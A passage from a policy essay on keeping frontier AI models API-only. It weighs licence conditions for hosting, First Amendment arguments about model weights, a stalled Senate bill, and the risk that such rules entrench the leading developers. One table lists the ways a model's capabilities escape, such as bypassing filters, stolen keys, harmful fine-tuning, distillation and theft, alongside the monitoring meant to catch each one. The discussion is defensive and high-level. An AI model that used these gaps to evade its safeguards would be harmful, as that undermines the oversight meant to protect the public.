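Waiting a year loses a quarter of the benefits. If the year has a chance *d* of revealing a danger that exists, the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 100 × (1 − *d*), or 3.5 + 10*d*. This exceeds 8, the expected value of releasing immediately, only if *d* is above 45%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that no equivalent model becomes public in the meantime. It illustrates why an API-only stage should include planned tests, since a year in which nobody looks for dangers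 mainly deprives people of the benefits.

The Commerce Department revisited its June decision, but without published criteria. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight but calls the June order arbitrary. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that a series of such decisions can come to work like a rule that nobody debated. The problem persisted in October, when the administration had still not published its new framework for AI models and, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, it was unclear which models the framework covered.

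### A condition for each way out

A ban on release covers only publication. To address the other ways a model's capabilities can escape, a regulator could attach conditions to the licence for hosting it.

Some of these conditions could build on what developers already do. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October Anthropic restricted customers' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation and separated its older and newer models more strictly, to protect the models' reasoning traces. A licence could require an outside test of such measures.

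| Way out | What the licence would require | Evidence a regulator could inspect | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Filters, and monitoring of agents in public use and internal tests | Outside attempts to bypass the filters; response times to severe alerts | One dangerous answer, or many requests that each look harmless |
| Disguised customers | Stricter identity checks for more dangerous abilities, including at resellers and cloud partners | Samples of customer records; how quickly banned groups return | Stolen keys, hired identities and unauthorised resellers |
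| Fine-tuning | Checks on whole datasets and tuned models; filters on every version | A register of versions; results from harmful jobs planted by the regulator | Harmful patterns that the checks miss |
| Distillation | Protected reasoning traces; comparison of accounts | A trial in which testers try to train a student on a fixed budget | Small, well-chosen collections of answers |
| Theft | Security matched to the model's abilities; a list of everyone who can reach the weights | Inspections and simulated break-ins; confidential reports of attempted thefts | Leading state attackers and thefts that nobody notices |

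A regulator could test the provider on several of these conditions without warning. For example, it could submit 20 harmful fine-tuning jobs under false names and count how many the provider caught. If the true detection rate were 56%, about what Egler and colleagues' best agent achieved, the provider would usually catch between 7 and 15. A test of this size could expose a very poor system but not rank two similar ones.

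### Foreign models and existing habits

One objection is that a national rule doesn't stop foreign developers from publishing their models, which are already popular. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* puts Chinese models at about 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but large companies use Chinese models too. For example, Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen.

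The US government has so far been reluctant to restrict these models. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials were considering making companies publicly disclose which Chinese models they use. The chairmen of two House committees want to go further and ban Chinese models from federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Criminals could still download the models under either measure.

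A national rule can still delay the spread of abilities that only domestic developers have, until an open-weight model catches up. It would also prevent foreign developers from fine-tuning an American company's best model directly, which is easier than distilling it. Regulators also have some influence over foreign open-weight models that local companies host. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved providers based in the United States, and a law could require such providers to use filters and keep logs. But once a foreign developer has published an equivalent model, forbidding the release of the domestic one achieves little, so the ban should end.

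Most of the developers concerned already keep their best models hosted, so the ban would largely leave current practice unchanged. But a company's interests can change. A developer that fell behind might publish its best model to win users or undercut a rival. A bankrupt one might sell its weights to the highest bidder, and a successful one might publish an old model that no longer earned money but was still dangerous. The ban would prevent these later choices. Until those interests change, its main effect would come from the conditions attached to hosting.

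### Whether the rule restrains speech

In the United States, a developer could argue that the rule violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which forbid speech before it happens. A ban on publishing weights could be a prior restraint only if weights count as speech.

The argument for protection draws on a case from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wrote an encryption program, and the State Department refused him permission to publish it. A federal appeals court held that his source code was speech because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court expressly did not decide whether object code was also speech. It then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the ruling has no legal force, though other courts have adopted its reasoning.

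Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment reasoning that protects source code does not extend to weights. Programmers can read source code, but even an expert cannot understand a model by reading its billions of weights, which are mainly used to make a machine act. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, since someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation, and a ban might stop people from using a model to express themselves. An API-only rule is easier to defend against the concern about users' expression than a complete ban, because people can still use the hosted model.

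Paradis (2024) replies in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that a language model is data representing a large body of human speech, not a set of instructions, and that its developer exercises editorial judgment in choosing that speech. He argues that it doesn't matter that nobody can read the raw numbers, since a digital image is also unreadable until software decodes it. He would therefore apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. He thinks some regulation could still survive, especially where national security is at stake.

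Paradis is right that unreadability alone cannot justify denying protection. But decoding an image returns a picture that someone made, while a model produces countless answers that nobody chose. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein make a similar point in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare essay on a Californian AI bill. They favour a more lenient test, in which a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restrict speech no more than that interest requires. They think a rule aimed at dangerous abilities would pass, but one that set deliberately impossible safety standards or rejected developers' safety claims without review could fail.

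Under either test, the government would find it easier to defend a ban on models that have shown specific dangerous abilities than a ban on all weights above a certain size. Its case would also weaken once an equivalent model was public.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think weights are probably not protected speech. They expect that even if a court disagreed, a licensing scheme would survive as an "administrative prior restraint" if it had clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts and a burden of proof on the government. A scheme to keep AI research papers secret would face a much harder test, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A ban on release should therefore cover weights but not papers about them.

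Mark and Scher also argue that Congress would have to create the licensing power, because courts might not let an agency claim so much authority under an older law. The June letter relied partly on a 2018 provision about "emerging or foundational technologies", a use that Mayer Brown calls novel. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) makes clear that Mark and Scher's analysis is a starting point rather than a settled view.

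Others see more legal risk. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible advice even for a legislator who agrees with Rozenshtein. Clear standards and quick access to a court would have answered much of the criticism of the June order.

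### Testing, fixed periods, security and chips

Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers mandatory safety testing for both open and closed models. In July 2026, as Washington debated how to respond to Kimi K3, he denied wanting to outlaw open-weight models, saying that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (quoted in Shepard and Eastland). He did say that such models pose greater risks of cyber and biological attacks. He also called for strong chip controls and action against distillation.

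How far a testing requirement differs from an API-only rule depends on what the testers assume. If they test every model with its safeguards in place, an open-weight model may pass even though its users can remove them. If they test each model as people could use it, they would remove an open-weight model's safeguards first but leave a hosted model's filters on. The same model might then pass as a hosted service and fail as a download. A law that treated both kinds of model alike could thus forbid the release of dangerous models without mentioning APIs. Unlike an API-only rule, it would let developers release harmless models, but it would rely heavily on the tests.

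A regulator could also forbid release for a fixed period, such as six months after a model's hosted launch. Developers and customers would know when the restriction ended, and the regulator would have to justify any extension. But the end date would not depend on whether the danger had passed. The regulator could therefore end the period early if someone else released an equivalent model, and extend it if tests found a serious danger that was still confined to hosted models.

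A regulator could instead require strong security and let the developer decide whether to publish. This would make sense if the government worried mainly about a rival state stealing a model it could not yet build. It would not stop a developer from guarding its weights for a year and then posting them online.

Unlike all of these rules, chip controls can affect foreign developers, but they do nothing about models that already exist and depend on consistent enforcement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. Members of both parties have since tried to add tighter limits to the annual defence bill. Such limits could lengthen the open-weight lag, which would keep a domestic ban on release useful for longer.

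### The Senate draft

In September 2026 a group of senators was negotiating a bill that would come closer than any existing federal law to giving the government a general power over deployment. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that the bill would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies to be able to challenge the decision in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

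According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask companies to prove they were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators had not published the bill's text and were still arguing over who would run the tests.

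In these accounts, "release" seems to mean offering a model to the public in any form, including through an API. If the final bill allowed officials only to block or permit a model, they could not allow hosting while forbidding publication of its weights. They might approve a risky download rather than ban a useful service, or block the service because they feared the download. An explicit API-only option would avoid this.

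The talks stalled, and on 29 September *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that no committee would act before the November elections. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress. In November Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the committee responsible for the bill, said he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). So the power to block models had not become law, and any new attempt will probably have to wait until 2027.

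President Trump has suggested that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI. The Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. Open models also have political support. In September Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open-source models (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026), and in December a software trade group urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

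## Whether the rule would entrench the leading developers

A ban on releasing weights also stops other companies from hosting the model, so it may protect the developers that already lead the market. When weights are public, many companies can sell access to the same model, and competition pushes its price toward the cost of computing. The ban prevents this for the most capable models. New companies may also find the ban harder to comply with than established ones. Customers then depend on a few providers, which also decide what the models may be used for. The Axios article *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting the largest companies.

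### Many sellers of one model

Suppose a model costs $1 in computing per million tokens. Its developer can charge $5 if nobody else sells anything comparable. Once the weights are public, another company can offer the same model for $2, and a third for $1.50. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, credits this kind of competition with pushing the prices of Chinese open-weight models toward the cost of computing.

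He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, sent the same tasks to competing hosts of six open-weight models. Up to 11 companies hosted one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B. For another model, the most expensive host charged 8.8 times as much as the cheapest. Customers who chose the cheapest reliable host whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best saved a median of 50% compared with the most expensive host.

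Competition had not pushed every host's price down to cost. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, which explains some of the difference in price, but price did not predict accuracy. Eleven hosts of Llama 3.3 70B scored between 40% and 75% on the same mathematics problems. Customers therefore have to test the hosts to get the full benefit of competition, and a small business may not know how.

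Prices at the frontier support the argument less. The table uses figures from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) by Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank. The last column gives the total cost of running one standard set of tests, which depends on how many tokens each model uses as well as on its prices.

| Model | Weights | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the tests |
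|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3 | $15 | $2,437 |
| Grok 4.5 | Hosted only | $2 | $6 | $640 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hosted only | $5 | $30 | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hosted only | $5 | $25 | $3,753 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Hosted only | $10 | $50 | $5,631 |

Kimi K3 was cheaper than its closest rivals but nearly four times as expensive to test as Grok 4.5, a slightly less capable hosted model. Developers of closed models can therefore undercut one another too. These comparisons use Moonshot's launch price for K3, and other hosts might charge less. DeepSeek's R1 undercut its rival by more in January 2025, when it cost $2.19 per million output tokens, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview.

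### Where the money is

Customers have often chosen closed models over cheaper open ones. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied usage on OpenRouter in 2025. According to the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, they found that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, at an average of six times the price of competing open models. MIT Sloan adds that open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that large price differences had only a weak effect on demand.

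Usage has since shifted heavily toward open-weight models. In a June 2026 snapshot of OpenRouter described by the investor Tunguz, they had 69.1% of the tokens that could be classified as open or closed. But if closed models still cost six times as much per token, their 30.9% would bring in about 73% of the revenue. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so the shift may be slower elsewhere.

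A mandate limited to the most capable models would therefore not affect most of this volume, but it would cover the part of the market where developers can charge the most. Since the leading American developers already keep their best models closed, the mandate would prevent competition among hosts from developing there.

Market prices around K3's release give some evidence of how much publication threatens the leading developers. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, shares in Zhipu fell 35.1% and shares in MiniMax 17.1%, while futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic fell only 5.0% and 1.8%. Taboga suggests that large American companies are protected by things other than the model, such as bundled products, customers' trust, and enough computers to serve everyone. If so, publication threatens them less than critics assume, and a ban on it would protect them less. But the figures cannot isolate the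 effect of K3, because the war between the United States and Iran escalated again during those days, investors were already revaluing chip companies, and the futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges where prices may be unreliable.

### Fixed costs and the need for servers

Some compliance costs are about the same for any developer. If the required tests and paperwork cost $5 million per model, they would add about 3% to the estimated $170 million in computing that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, but 85% to the roughly $5.9 million that DeepSeek reported for R1 and the model it was based on. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research, and other analysts have doubted it, so the true percentage would be smaller. Still, Mike Masnick warns on the technology site Techdirt that mandatory testing can turn into expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford.

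An API-only rule costs developers more than a testing requirement alone, because they must serve every user themselves or find a host the regulator accepts. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after K3's launch when demand exceeded its capacity. A small developer that publishes its weights can leave hosting to other companies. Under an API-only rule, it would probably need a large cloud partner, and several of those have invested in its rivals: Amazon in Anthropic and OpenAI, Alphabet in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI.

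### Dependence on a few providers

Surveys show a concentrated business market but differ on which company leads it. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, surveyed more than 150 technical leaders. The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* gives Anthropic 32% of business use in that survey, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. A survey of 100 executives by the venture capital firm a16z put OpenAI first, with about 56% of large companies' spending on models. eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that those executives expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to have a combined 89% in 2026.

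Only 11% of the teams in Menlo's survey had changed provider in the previous year. This could mean they were locked in, or that they were satisfied, since 66% had moved to a newer model from the same company. Many large businesses also use several providers, which makes any one of them easier to leave. But a second hosted provider does not help much if both forbid the same use.

According to The Next Web, a competitor, Zhipu, launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after Fable 5 was suspended, and cited the suspension as evidence that customers could not rely on American models. Zhipu's shares rose 33%, though investors may have been responding to the model as well as to the sales pitch.

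### The letters of July 2026

The competition argument became prominent when reports emerged that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies sent the administration a letter of protest. According to the Atlantic Council, they cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products, and warned that losing foreign models would "entrench incumbents". The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* quotes group member Suhail Doshi, who predicted that hundreds of companies would fail and that the survivors would all have to buy from Anthropic.

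Two days later Nvidia published its own letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Hugging Face, Palantir, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz. The letter argues that open weights create competition among developers, cloud companies and application makers, and that dependence on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". The signatories accept that weights cannot be recalled but oppose a ban on publishing them.

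Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* observes that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft did resell access to other companies' models. OpenAI and Google, which develop closed frontier models, signed over the following weekend. Amazon, AMD and Intel also joined. By 3 August, the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 names, but Anthropic was not among them.

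The letter's signatories had plenty to gain. Wider access to models means more customers for Nvidia's chips. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that Nvidia also wants such customers because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend on it less, partly by building their own chips. Replit, which sells programming tools built on other companies' models, told her that Chinese models could put pressure on prices. She suspects that OpenAI was worried about officials deciding which models a company may offer. Days before signing, OpenAI had been warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, and the letter did not oblige it to publish any of its own.

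Anthropic has the opposite interest. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that cheap open models could reduce Anthropic's and OpenAI's profit margins as both companies prepare to go public. Amodei, who supports testing both open and closed models, conceded in Anthropic's reply that a ban on American businesses using open-weight models "would protect US AI companies from competition", but said this had never been his goal.

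Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argued that if tests can find dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, Anthropic's proposed crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only handicaps cheaper competitors. This would be right if every developer submitted to the tests, but a developer abroad may not, and making distillation harder could then delay dangerous abilities in its models. Masnick is right, though, that the same delay would benefit Anthropic financially.

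Nvidia's letter applies more directly to an API-only rule than the startups' letter does, because it opposes restrictions on publishing weights, including those of American models. The startups wanted to keep using foreign models, and a domestic ban on releasing weights would not take Kimi K3 away from them.

### How few developers a high threshold would bind

A rule with a high capability threshold would bind few companies, most of them already established. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five, in an analysis of a proposal for testing before release. Companies could still publish models below the threshold, and startups could still build on them. Even without the rule, hardly any startup can raise enough money to train a model above the threshold.

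These replies resolve most of the worry about ordinary startups, but they are less convincing for companies trying to catch up with the leaders. A leader that earns its money from a hosted service gives up little by promising not to publish its weights. A challenger with a good model but few customers may want to publish them because it cannot match the leader's sales staff and servers. The rule therefore burdens the challenger more, even though it applies equally to both. High training costs do not resolve the complaint about hosts either, since a host needs servers but does not have to train anything.

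However, the company that publishes a model may itself be very large. Meta released Llama while it ran some of the world's largest social networks, and Alibaba supports Qwen with its cloud and retail businesses. Developers have made more than 150,000 variants of Qwen, according to the Manhattan Institute. Masnick himself expects a successful open-weight model to become basic infrastructure for a generation of software. Its developer could then greatly influence technical standards, though it could not shut down users' copies of the model.

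So far, US federal policy has not disfavored open models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the voluntary review process completed in August 2026 apparently does not cover them.

### Terms against training a competing model

Leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models. A company would break its contract if it bought answers to programming questions and used them to train a small coding assistant for sale, even if it paid full price under its own name and deceived nobody.

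The developers have a reasonable case for such terms. Distilling a model costs far less than training the original. If everyone could copy a new model at once, investors would have less reason to fund the next one. The protection is also modest, since a contract binds only the customers who accepted it.

Critics reply that the terms restrict far more than copying. A customer who learns something from a consultant can normally use it to build a better product. In its letter, Nvidia describes distillation as part of the same tradition of learning from existing technology, and distinguishes it from unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models. Masnick points out that AI developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking, which makes it awkward for them to insist that nobody may learn from their models' output.

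How much the terms restrain competition depends on which other models' outputs a newcomer can train on. Many open-weight models have licences that allow almost any use. Among releases with more than 20 billion weights, the Manhattan Institute counts 81% of Chinese models and 29% of American ones under two such licences. A newcomer can train on the outputs of these models and ignore the closed developers' terms. But if a law forbids publishing the weights of the strongest models, every developer at that level may prohibit using its outputs to train competitors. Together, these contracts would then have almost the same effect as a law against the practice.

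The terms are also badly suited to containment because they depend on whether the student competes with the provider, which has little to do with whether it is dangerous. They cover a rival's harmless translation model but may not cover a criminal's private hacking model. A regulator that punished fraudulent collection and tested students for dangerous abilities would not need these terms. It could bar providers of API-only models from enforcing them against customers who buy openly and whose students pass the tests. Providers would lose some income, but they would have less power to choose their competitors.

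### Thresholds, expiry dates and fair access

A threshold based on training cost can cover more companies as training gets cheaper. If the cost of reaching a given ability fell by two thirds each year, a $100 million model would cost less than $4 million to reproduce after three years. A fixed limit on abilities has the same problem, because startups may later do routinely what only five companies can do today.

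The regulator could instead set the threshold just above the best model that anyone can already download. American startups could then publish anything up to the level of their foreign rivals. The regulator should measure the specific dangerous abilities, because a general score can mislead. K3 ranked third overall on one widely used index but was far behind the leaders at attacking software. But each foreign release would raise the limit, so a reckless developer abroad would in effect decide what American companies could publish. The regulator could refuse to raise the limit for the few abilities where even one more copy matters.

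An expiry date limits how long the rule can shield anyone. However, expiry only permits publication, and the Manhattan Institute notes that the leading developers do not publish even their older models. Expiry would therefore mainly help challengers who want to release their weights. *Position* (2025) instead proposes requiring frontier developers to publish small "analog" versions of their models. These would be useful for research but would put little pressure on frontier prices, because a customer who needs the full model cannot replace it with a small one.

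Fair-access duties address dependence more directly. They could require a provider to publish its prices, offer competitors the same terms as other customers, and give reasons and notice before closing an account. The duties would also have to cover speed and quality, since a provider could otherwise charge a rival the standard price for a worse service. They should include an emergency exception that lets the provider suspend a suspected attacker at once, with a quick appeal afterwards. Without that exception, the duties would weaken one of the main advantages of hosting.

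The regulator could also encourage developers to license their weights to several approved hosts. The hosts would compete on price and reliability while the weights stayed under control. This would preserve some of the competition that open weights allow, but the developer would still set the licence fee, and each additional host would be another place from which someone could steal the weights.

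### Scheduled releases in exchange for antitrust protection

The Manhattan Institute proposes a safe harbour that would protect developers from antitrust liability when they share information about security threats and distillation. In return, developers would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers want to share this information but worry that doing so could break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Just Security reports that cautious company lawyers are often blamed for the lack of cooperation, and that the government made matters worse in late 2024 by withdrawing its general guidance on collaboration between competitors.

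This fits an API-only rule quite well. The newest model could stay hosted while an older or smaller one went through evaluation, and businesses could plan around the next release. It also addresses a weakness of expiry dates, because developers that accept the bargain must publish something.

The difficulty is deciding what they must publish. A model has to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to release, without giving away the developer's secrets. The Manhattan Institute thinks such models exist but admits that the range may be narrow. Developers would have an incentive to offer the weakest model that qualified, so the agreement would need a minimum standard that rises as the best open models improve. If no model met both that standard and the safety tests, the regulator would have to waive the release requirement or withdraw the safe harbour.

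A government may not want to withdraw legal protection from developers that share warnings about attackers and stolen accounts but publish nothing, because those warnings still protect the public. It would also have to keep the protection narrow, because companies that may lawfully discuss how to stop distillation could easily move on to discussing which customers to refuse or what to charge them.
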